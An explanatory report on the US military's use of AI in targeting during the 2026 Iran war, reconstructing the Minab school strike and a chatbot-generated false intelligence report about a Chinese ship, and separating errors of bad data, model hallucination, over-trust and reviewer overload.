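# The Pentagon's growing investment in AI after the reported targeting errors of 2026

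## How the US military finds, checks and approves a target

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and cites media reports in which US officials confirmed American involvement. The US military relied on AI more in that campaign than in any earlier one, and the Pentagon has continued to expand its use of AI since.

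The official case for AI in targeting is mostly about speed. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. He said in March that AI tools turn hours or days of work into seconds and that humans will always make the final decision to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that people now have so little time to review each target that "mistakes will be made". Judging between these views requires knowing what happens to a target before anyone fires at it.

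### From database entry to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, set out the rules for targeting in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). A target could be, for example, a warehouse on an Iranian naval base.

The warehouse has an entry in a database long before any war. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's military intelligence service, keeps records there on thousands of potential enemy locations, each with a "basic encyclopedia" number. Each record has one agency responsible for keeping it current. For the building in Minab, that was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to an unnamed person cited in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

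A second agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), provides and examines satellite imagery. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers should use NGA imagery or data to update it and verify the target, which means checking that it still matches the records. Central Command's officers are also responsible for checking what the agencies send them. The New York Times (2026) described these duties on March 11 and added that the checks sometimes do not happen in the opening days of a war.

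The next step is target development, which means identifying a site, establishing its use, and recording it as something that may lawfully be attacked. An analyst nominates the warehouse and opens an electronic folder for its intelligence, planning and legal information. The folder is filled in stages, starting with a basic identification and ending with the exact points where weapons should land. Partway through, the warehouse is added to a list of candidate targets.

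Candidate targets then go through up to two checks. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the site does what analysts think it does. In validation, a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which limit when troops may use force. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would strain the agencies, and reserve it for sites that the commander thinks are easy to mischaracterize or may also have a civilian use. Doubts from the agencies do not restrict the commander's authority to attack.

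So the check aimed most directly at mistaken identity depends on somebody already suspecting a mistake. The no-strike list includes places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as schools and hospitals, and the doctrine requires staff to update it continuously. It has a similar weakness, because it can protect a school only if somebody has recorded the building as a school.

After validation, the warehouse goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on how to attack it. A specialist called a weaponeer works out which munition, and how many, would produce the desired damage. Trained staff estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property. If that estimate exceeds the command's limit, the decision moves up to the defense secretary or the president. A military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement, and the commander approves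 a ranked list. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that a three-star officer (a lieutenant general or vice admiral) usually gives approval, but that a sensitive target can require someone more senior.

Planners turn the approved list into orders for particular units. During the operation, staff should confirm that each planned target still serves the objectives and that its location is correct. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and may recommend another attack.

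The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which is for targets that planners know about in advance. Dynamic targeting is for targets found during the current day's operations, such as a missile launcher that has just come out of hiding. The same general standards apply, though the staff may know less about the target when they attack it.

### What Maven does

Project Maven began with the first stage of this process. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that in 2017 intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Maven's engineers trained computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, to search the footage and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

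Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, not only to watch them, according to a book excerpt published by Breaking Defense (2026). Google, the first major technology partner, left in 2018 after protests over the work, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the models had reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, before Google left.

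Shabibi also recounts an early case from the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and took off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

The current product, the Maven Smart System, is much broader than the original video tool. It is Palantir's software for combining intelligence from many sources and helping staff find, rank and process targets. The Pentagon has moved to make it a program of record, which would give it formal status and its own place in the budget. The system mainly replaced a great deal of manual copying. Staff used to work across "eight or nine systems", Stanley said in a March demonstration, and "humans were literally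 moving detections left and right" to get from a sighting to a strike (quoted in Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

Maven's models search satellite and other imagery for objects, and the system compares the results with open sources and classified records, probably including the DIA's databases, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). A user can move a detection, such as one of the imaginary warehouse, straight into a targeting workflow. The Washington Post reported that while the US was planning its strikes on Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

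*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a Palantir conference where Stanley explained that, at the weapons stage, the system identifies the unit best placed to attack and proposes munitions and lines of approach. After the strike, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

AI's role in the legal review is less clear. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, mentions reports that the Pentagon uses AI even to evaluate whether an attack would be legal, a step that doctrine assigns to a lawyer. Maven helps move a request for approval through the chain of command, according to a 2024 Pentagon release that Chatham House cites, but a person still has to give the approval.

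Neither Stanley's testimony nor Klare's account mentions a function for checking whether an old record is still true, which is a notable gap because the system uses those records. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work in 2017, told The Washington Post that supplying current and accurate data was "your biggest challenge". Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries seldom ask for harm-prevention features in AI tools and so do not get them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, worries about how the parts connect. In the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she describes a chain of algorithms in which each has its own flaws and feeds the next, and the people at the end tend to accept the result.

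Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He added that the time needed to synchronize targeting across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not say which steps either figure covers. Searching and combining data could plausibly take seconds, but it is hard to believe that a validation board or a lawyer could review a target that quickly.

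In an army exercise called Scarlet Dragon, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The next goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Neither figure measures how many of the decisions were correct.

### What Claude adds

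Maven's core functions are older than large language models, which are AI systems that read and write ordinary text. Anthropic's large language model, Claude, was added to Maven in late 2024. Dawn's *AI at war* explains that Claude lets people question Maven in plain language, which opened the software to far more users. Anthropic later fell out with the Pentagon because it refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. By May the Pentagon had recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over Anthropic's role.

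Reports conflict on whether Claude helped choose targets in Iran. The New York Times wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, likewise described it as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and simplifies the operator's work but does not directly recommend targets.

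Other accounts give AI a larger role. Multiple sources familiar with US operations told CNN that tools like Claude had sifted the data to flag potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas). Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by strategic importance.

Some of these accounts may describe the same fact in different words. Under the doctrine, a site is only a candidate until it passes validation, so one newspaper's "point of interest" could easily be another's "potential target". The accounts of how the sites were ranked are harder to reconcile. The Post credits the ranking to Maven, Klare credits it to the combined system, and neither specifies Claude's share. Anthropic and Palantir both declined to comment to the Post. The accounts agree that Claude helped people work through candidate sites,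 but it is unclear whether Claude also ranked them by importance.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

People arguing about military AI often confuse decision-support systems with autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that provides information or recommendations for a decision that a person then makes. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

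*US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (Georgia Tech, 2026) classifies Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which helped the Israeli military identify targets in Gaza, as decision-support systems. Autonomous weapons can be old or simple. A land mine has a crude form of autonomy, and the Patriot air-defense system has long had a fully automatic mode. In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026), retired general Ross Coffman gives the more modern example of a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-equipped sensor detects movement.

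By these definitions Maven is decision support, because it has no warhead and a person has to approve the strike. But its role extends much closer to the use of a weapon than that of a program that only sorts photographs. In Stanley's demonstration, the user identified a target, received a proposed plan of attack and acted on it, all in the same software. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The dispute over systems like Maven is about how much judgment a person still exercises when clicking to approve a strike.

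### The scale of the campaign

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, according to military fact sheets and statements compiled in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). Central Command's total had reached 5,500 by March 11, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated April 6, put the number above 13,000.

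General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated that total on April 8, after a ceasefire, and said it covered 38 days. He said 4,000 of the targets were dynamic, meaning they appeared once aircraft were already in the air, according to *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) from the U.S. Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The overall average was about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's rate. Cooper's predecessor, General Michael Kurilla, has said that Central Command built its system to attack over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, so the first day's rate was close to what the system was designed for.

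These counts of targets struck do not show how many AI proposed. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven suggested "hundreds of targets". A former senior defense official told the Post that the United States had spent decades drawing up targets for a possible war with Iran, so some of the sites on the 2026 lists may have been identified before Maven existed.

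## How a school in Minab came to be struck

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab was probably one of those older sites. The same former official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the building had not already been on a target list. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation as of October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), so most of what the public knows about the error comes from unnamed people. The site's history is much better documented, because satellites photographed it for more than a decade.

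### From base to school

In 2013 the building stood inside a walled compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. Amnesty International's investigation *USA/Iran*, which drew on more than 30 satellite images, identified the occupant as a missile brigade of the IRGC's navy. Shiva Amelirad, who represents Iranian teachers' unions abroad, told Amnesty that the building had once been the compound's command headquarters.

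By October 2016, new walls separated the building from the base, two guard posts were gone, and three new gates led outside. The Post dates the wall to 2015. Google Earth images show a play area from 2017 onward, and The New York Times found a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Amnesty saw people in front of the school in an image from December 1, 2025, three months before the strike.

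The school could be identified without satellite imagery. It had a "years-long online presence", according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). It belonged to a network of more than 30 schools with the same name, set up for families with ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers on the base and others came from local families, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

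It is still unclear exactly when the school opened. The base next door remained a military site, so an old record of the compound would have been accurate for most of the buildings, but not for the school. It would also have omitted the walls built around a medical clinic in 2022.

### The morning of February 28

The first bombs of the war fell on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. local time. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and hundreds of children are thought to have been in the Minab school. At around 10, the staff began calling parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. A satellite image from 10:23 shows the school and the base undamaged.

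A Minab resident told the Associated Press that a man had collected his ten-year-old son and offered two younger relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on the way. Ten minutes later, the man heard the explosions.

The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45, but survivors put it later. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks conflicts, quotes a teacher who was in the schoolyard with her preschoolers when the first missile hit at about 11:16. Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost both his sons, told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the attack began. The first social media posts appeared shortly after 11:30. The later time looks more likely because these accounts match closely.

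Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. The teacher described two, less than a minute apart, and a UN fact-finding mission later gave the same number. Iran's Education Ministry said there were three. Karyanipak heard three or four large explosions, but some could have come from the base, which was also under attack that morning.

Just Security's account describes three missiles. After the first one hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile then struck that room. This is hard to reconcile with what survivors remember. An 11-year-old girl said the second missile came a few seconds after the first, and Karyanipak remembered a gap of five or ten seconds. That is not enough time to move a group of children and telephone their parents, and other accounts agree that the calls had started well before the strike. Just Security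 asks whether anybody in the US command reassessed the target between missiles, but nobody would have had time to do so if the survivors are right about the interval.

### The missiles

A video that Iran's Mehr News Agency posted on March 8 shows a missile hitting the base. Eight munitions experts told the Post that it appeared to be a Tomahawk, a precision-guided cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships. Amnesty reached the same view but noted that this missile did not hit the school. Iranian state television also showed fragments consistent with a Tomahawk and said they came from the weapon that struck the children, a claim Amnesty could not verify.

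Evidence besides the fragments also points to American responsibility. Only the United States used Tomahawks in this war, and General Caine confirmed on March 2 that the Navy had fired them in southern Iran on the first day. Israel said it had no part in the strike, and two Israeli officials told the Post that nobody had discussed this target with the Israeli military beforehand.

The pattern of damage makes a stray missile unlikely. Amnesty counted 12 damaged or destroyed structures on the base, the nearest about 74 meters from the school, and concluded that guided weapons had also hit the school directly. The school's roof had collapsed flat, which is typical of an attack from above. The UN mission also rejected the idea that an attack on the base had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026).

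Multiple people familiar with the strike told the Post that the building was on a US target list and may have been mistaken for a military site. Anzalone describes the strike as intentional targeting of a school building, but a planner could have targeted the building intentionally without knowing it was a school.

### The death toll

The published figures differ partly because Iranian authorities revised their own count, and partly because outside researchers could not reach the site.

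| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Iran's Education Ministry | 149 students |
| Early March | Iranian state media | 168 |
| March 11 | Iranian officials, in The New York Times | At least 175 |
| April 9 | The prosecutor of Minab County | 156, including 120 students |
| By July | Airwars | 157 to 168, including at least 123 children |
| September | UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |

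The figures around 157 are the most reliable because they rest on lists of names. Airwars spent months matching victims to family members and press interviews, and it named 157 people, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. The UN mission's figures are identical, so the mission may have relied on Airwars' work or on the same sources. The prosecutor's total includes a six-month-old fetus and a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door.

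The prosecutor's revision is also believable because it went against the government's interest. Iran had already built a campaign around the number 168. Its soccer team arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins, and its team negotiating with the US called itself "Minab 168".

Some reports gave even higher death tolls. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story published by KSL, cites state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. The 168 appears to be the total death toll misreported as the number of children, especially since Airwars later named 26 members of the school staff. Boys studied on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many early articles called it a girls' school. By the prosecutor's count, 73 of the dead students were boys and 47 were girls.

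### Old data

The New York Times published the first detailed explanation on March 11, citing US officials and others who knew the preliminary findings of the military's investigation. They said the DIA had sent Central Command data on the building with a code that labeled it a military target, and that officers at Central Command then used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

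The Times's sources could not explain why nobody had double-checked the information, or say whether the DIA had anything newer. The agency had historically given Iran's navy lower priority than Iranian missiles, China and North Korea, which may explain the neglect.

Several outlets confirmed the central finding in March. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) relied on one US official, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) relied on two. An account in Hürriyet Daily News cited a US official and a second person briefed on the findings. The same few officials may have spoken to several reporters, so these sources can't be added together.

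The Post's sources, also on March 11, were less sure what the planners thought the building was. One said the planners had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. A third said there had been "some confusion" at first about why the building was on the list.

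The military had made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to the Times, military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

On March 18 Albergotti reported in the news outlet Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign. They said analysts overlooked subtle changes in satellite images and either missed the public information about the school or did not add it to the database. They said reviewers would also have checked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images if anything had seemed odd.

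Much of this describes what normally happens. Albergotti's sources thought the compound "would have been" a deliberate target from a long-standing list, and it was unclear whether anyone had requested the image comparison. The article is good evidence that the mistake could have arisen without AI, but weaker evidence of what Maven did with the record afterward.

### The analyst's note

The Associated Press reported on July 2 that, according to a US official, one government analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before. Agencies and staffs did not share the discovery widely enough, and the people who developed the target did not know about it.

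The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes reporting by Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times on how the school could be struck. In 2019 an analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but none of them updated the official record.

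The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, so an analyst could record a correct observation in one system without changing what a targeting officer saw in another. MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

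The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If that is right, the age of the imagery cannot be the whole explanation, because the wall and gates were in place by 2016 and the play area by 2017, so an image from 2019 would have shown them. Newer images would have helped only if someone had examined them and corrected the record.

### The warnings

On July 7 CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior commanders had received warnings that the intelligence was old and had gone ahead anyway. The New Arab's summary of the CNN story, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), explains that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and prompted users to re-verify old information. Analysts had not finished updating the information before the strikes began.

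The sources said commanders had passed over the warnings for "expediency". *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a later CNN story by Cohen, describes a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources believed that the decision to pass over the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school. One of them said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, because "it was obviously old info".

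This allegation is more serious than a claim that a note was lost, because it describes a decision. The warnings reportedly concerned the age of the intelligence on targets in Iran and did not identify this building as a school. But a commander can order a new review of a site without knowing what has changed there.

### Maven's recommendation

Bloomberg made the most direct claim about AI on September 19, in an investigation that cited people involved in the military's internal review. According to the summary in EconoTimes, military records still labeled the school as a Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System recommended attacking it on the first day. The sources said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

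Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site before the attack, and linked this to staff cuts. Bloomberg's investigation did not find that Maven had ordered or carried out the attack.

The military's response gives the account some indirect support. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a civilian use. The military would have had little reason to make these changes if it thought Maven had nothing to do with the error. But they do not prove that the school would have survived with the new version, and Maven still cannot correct the official databases on its own.

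Former officials gave O'Connor a similar account in November, saying that the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Most of these findings can be true at once. An old record listed the building as military. An analyst saw that it had become a school, but the correction never reached the target database. Commanders then received alerts that their intelligence was old and went ahead without updating it. Maven used the uncorrected record and recommended the site, and some of the staff trusted the recommendation. The outdated record is the best-supported part of this sequence, because every detailed account includes it. The bypassed warnings and Maven's recommendation each depend on one outlet's unnamed sources.

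The accounts conflict most clearly over the role of technology. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and data-processing programs and thought it unlikely that new technology had caused the error. Six months later, people involved in the review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school. The March officials may have been explaining where the false information came from, and Bloomberg's sources how it came to be used in a strike. The later account deserves more weight on the second point because the review had by then collected interviews with the service members involved. Whether this was an "AI error" depends on how the term is defined.

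Sources agree less about whether anybody checked the building shortly before the attack. Albergotti's sources described a final review as common practice. The Decoder reported that a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip the optional vetting on the first day of a campaign. But three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have had updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, though it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

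The accounts also differ on who was at fault. If the main problem was a note that never reached the database, much of the fault lies with the intelligence agencies and decades of software neglect. If commanders ignored warnings, it lies with Central Command and whoever set the schedule. Officials at each institution would have reason to prefer the version that blames the other, and readers cannot tell where most of the anonymous sources work.

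Israeli intelligence supplied many of the locations on the two countries' target lists, according to one Israeli and one American familiar with the planning. The Post could not establish whether any of that intelligence concerned the school. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and one person familiar with the planning did not know whether the school was among them. If it was, the explanation that its entry was left over from decades of planning would need revising.

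After a notable strike, DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Such a review might have settled some of these questions, but Cohen reported that as of early July commanders had not ordered one for Minab, which the sources called unprecedented. A US official disputed the criticism and said the separate investigation was meant to replace the review.

### What the Pentagon and the president have said

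The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site, a US official told the Associated Press. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. Public statements at the time were very different from these internal findings.

On March 7, a week after the strike, President Trump told reporters, "In my opinion, based on what I've seen, that was done by Iran." Two days later he suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, though it has none. When a reporter asked why he was the only official blaming Iran, he answered, "Because I just don't know enough about it," and said he would accept the result of the inquiry.

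Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on March 8 that the Pentagon was still investigating and that the US never targets civilians. On March 10 he alleged that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals. When the Post asked for more information, his office referred the paper to his remarks.

Admiral Cooper came closest to an admission. On May 19 he said that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). He also testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. According to Airwars, the military had still not officially admitted causing civilian harm as of June, and The Yeshiva World said on September 22 that its position had not changed.

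In late June Trump said that he had not read the Pentagon's report and that missiles had been "flying all over the place". "I don't think it was us," he said. In July he told Fox News it was possible that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike. But he now doubted that there could be a conclusive report, and suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated".

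The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

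## What counts as an AI error: the school and the Chinese ship

The officials who doubted that new technology had caused the mistake at Minab and those who said that Maven had recommended the school can both be right, because people use "AI error" for several different failures. Each needs a different fix. Warner and Romansky (2026) argue in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* that the services and agencies need a common way to talk about military AI.

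### Four meanings

If recent images show that the imaginary warehouse on the Iranian naval base is full of fishing nets, and the software labels it a missile store, the software has produced a false output from good data. When a language model does this by stating something its sources do not support, engineers call it a hallucination. The remedy is a more accurate model, more testing, or a design that shows a person the image or passage behind each claim.

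The intelligence agencies knew about this problem well before the war. In 2024 the CIA's first chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, said people should treat such models like a "crazy, drunk friend" (Fortune, 2024), meaning that they can offer real insight but also make things up.

Now suppose the warehouse did hold missiles until 2015 and nobody has updated the record since. The software reads the record correctly but wrongly reports that the missiles are still there. The problem is bad data, and the remedy is to keep records current, connect the databases, and show users how old each entry is. A more accurate model would not help if it had only the same record.

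This could be called an AI error because Maven's purpose is to combine many sources, and a buyer could reasonably expect it to flag a case where two of them disagree. Some people would disagree, just as they would not blame a calculator when someone types in the wrong number. Their view would be fair if Maven only retrieved records.

In another version of the story, a reviewer has plenty of time to study the picture of the fishing nets but approves the target anyway because the software ranked it highly. This is over-trust, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Defense One (2026) mentions a Wharton study in which people relied on a language model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The remedies are training and procedures that make reviewers reach their own view before they see the recommendation. The training is at an early stage. On December 7, a defense intelligence training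 board was still working on "very basic" AI requirements, according to *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026).

The software may also produce so many candidate sites that nobody opens the picture. In March Albergotti described this as the more immediate worry about military AI, because reviewers may fall behind the growing lists and approve targets without time to consider the danger to civilians. Adding reviewers would help, as would limiting the number of targets per day or requiring a recent, dated check before any site goes forward. Training would help much less, because even a reviewer who completely distrusts the software may not have time to check it.

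### The report on the Chinese ship

The clearest example of a false output became public on September 18, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

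The report came from an analyst in Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's elite units. The analyst had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. *ה-AI טעה בזיהוי* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, says this intelligence originated with the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst asked an AI chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo.

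The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that this format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN story in which four people familiar with the episode said the military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two, along with another source, said military planes were already in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI's help and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military then called off the operation.

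The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the error, but this appears to be a misreading of CNN's text, in which the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the problem. The difference matters because the analyst's own review had not stopped the mistake.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The decision to cancel the operation is consistent with the first claim, but the second is one unnamed person's opinion about something that did not happen. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter article critical of AI targeting, mentions a Wall Street Journal report that US special forces boarded another ship in the Indian Ocean in late 2025, seized Chinese-made components that officials believed were bound for Iran's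 missile program, and then let the ship continue. So a boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting, but an armed raid on a Chinese ship during a war, to find nuclear components that were not there, would still have been very dangerous.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026) in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state-linked Global Times. The distinction between commercial and government systems may not matter much for accuracy. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as relayed by Brittiney V. The distinction would matter more for secrecy, because the chatbot's answer drew on classified intelligence.

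The military gave no public account of the episode. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Central Command did not immediately respond to a later request from AFP, whose story ran in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account therefore comes only from CNN's unnamed sources, although several of them described the episode and no official disputes it in these reports.

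### Would the mistakes have happened anyway?

One way to find out what AI contributed is to imagine changing one thing at a time and ask whether the outcome would have been different.

| Question | Chinese ship | Minab school |
|---|---|---|
| Would it have happened with the same data and no AI? | Probably not | Quite possibly |
| Would a better model have prevented it? | Probably | Not if it had only the same record |
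| Would more time have prevented it? | Yes, if someone used it to read the underlying intelligence | Perhaps, if analysts used it to update the record |

The ship looks like a clear case of a false output because CNN's sources traced the mistake to the chatbot's identification of the cargo. There is no sign that anyone had misidentified the cargo before the chatbot did, though an analyst working by hand could have misread the same manifest, especially since some industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses.

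The main uncertainty is the manifest, which is not public. If it was misleading, the chatbot may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from bad data, and the case would look more like Minab.

A better model would probably have been right about this cargo, but it could still have made other errors. Thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies were already using a CIA chatbot called Osiris in 2024, according to Fortune. A model that is wrong once in a thousand answers would still give ten false answers in ten thousand queries, and analysts would have less reason to look for them because the model was usually right. Osiris worked only with unclassified and publicly or commercially available data, while the chatbot in the ship case also used classified signals intelligence, which fewer people are allowed to see and check.

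The late review shows that officials could find the error once they examined the report properly. Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Feng that AI creates risks when speed takes precedence over verification. That is true in general, but it isn't clear that the analyst was in a hurry. An extra day would not have helped if everyone had still treated the report as finished.

Over-trust also played a part. The analyst evidently over-trusted AI in the ordinary way, by accepting the chatbot's answer. The officers who received the report may not have known that AI was involved, and so trusted it as the work of a trained colleague. Teaching them to be skeptical of chatbots would not have helped much, but labeling the conclusions that came from AI might have, because they would have known what to check.

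At Minab, the same data could have led to the same strike without AI. The two central failures in The Decoder's account, the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems, can happen without AI. Outdated maps were enough to cause the Belgrade embassy bombing. Albergotti adds that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite photos would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

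But the same data would not necessarily have led to a strike at the same time, because Maven had made it much faster to draw up target lists. With slower tools, Central Command might have reached the school later in the war, or not at all. It might also have put the school near the top of a shorter list, since the compound appears to have been a known target for years. The published evidence is not enough to tell which would have happened.

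Whether a better model would have saved the school depends on the task it was given. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than the existing system of human analysts. A closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is a good argument for using AI to check old targets, but it applies to a system that is set up to look for changes and has access to recent images or the web. A better model for ranking targets would have ranked the school just as confidently if it had only the old record. Albergotti also made the argument in March, six months before Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site.

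More time might have helped, because analysts were reportedly still updating old intelligence when the strikes began. But earlier reviews of the building had not led anyone to correct the official record, so a few more days might not have been enough.

Minab is therefore a clear case of bad data. Over-trust and skipped checks are plausible but unproven additional causes. To establish over-trust, investigators would need to know what the reviewers saw and whether they would have approved the school as a target without Maven's recommendation. To blame AI for skipped checks, they would need to show that the software created the time pressure, because a commander who wants a very large opening attack can create the same pressure without AI.

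The reporting on Minab points to an old record that was already wrong, and there is no evidence that a model invented anything about the building. A false output is still possible in principle. Claude is a language model and can hallucinate, and *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that Central Command used it through Maven during the war.

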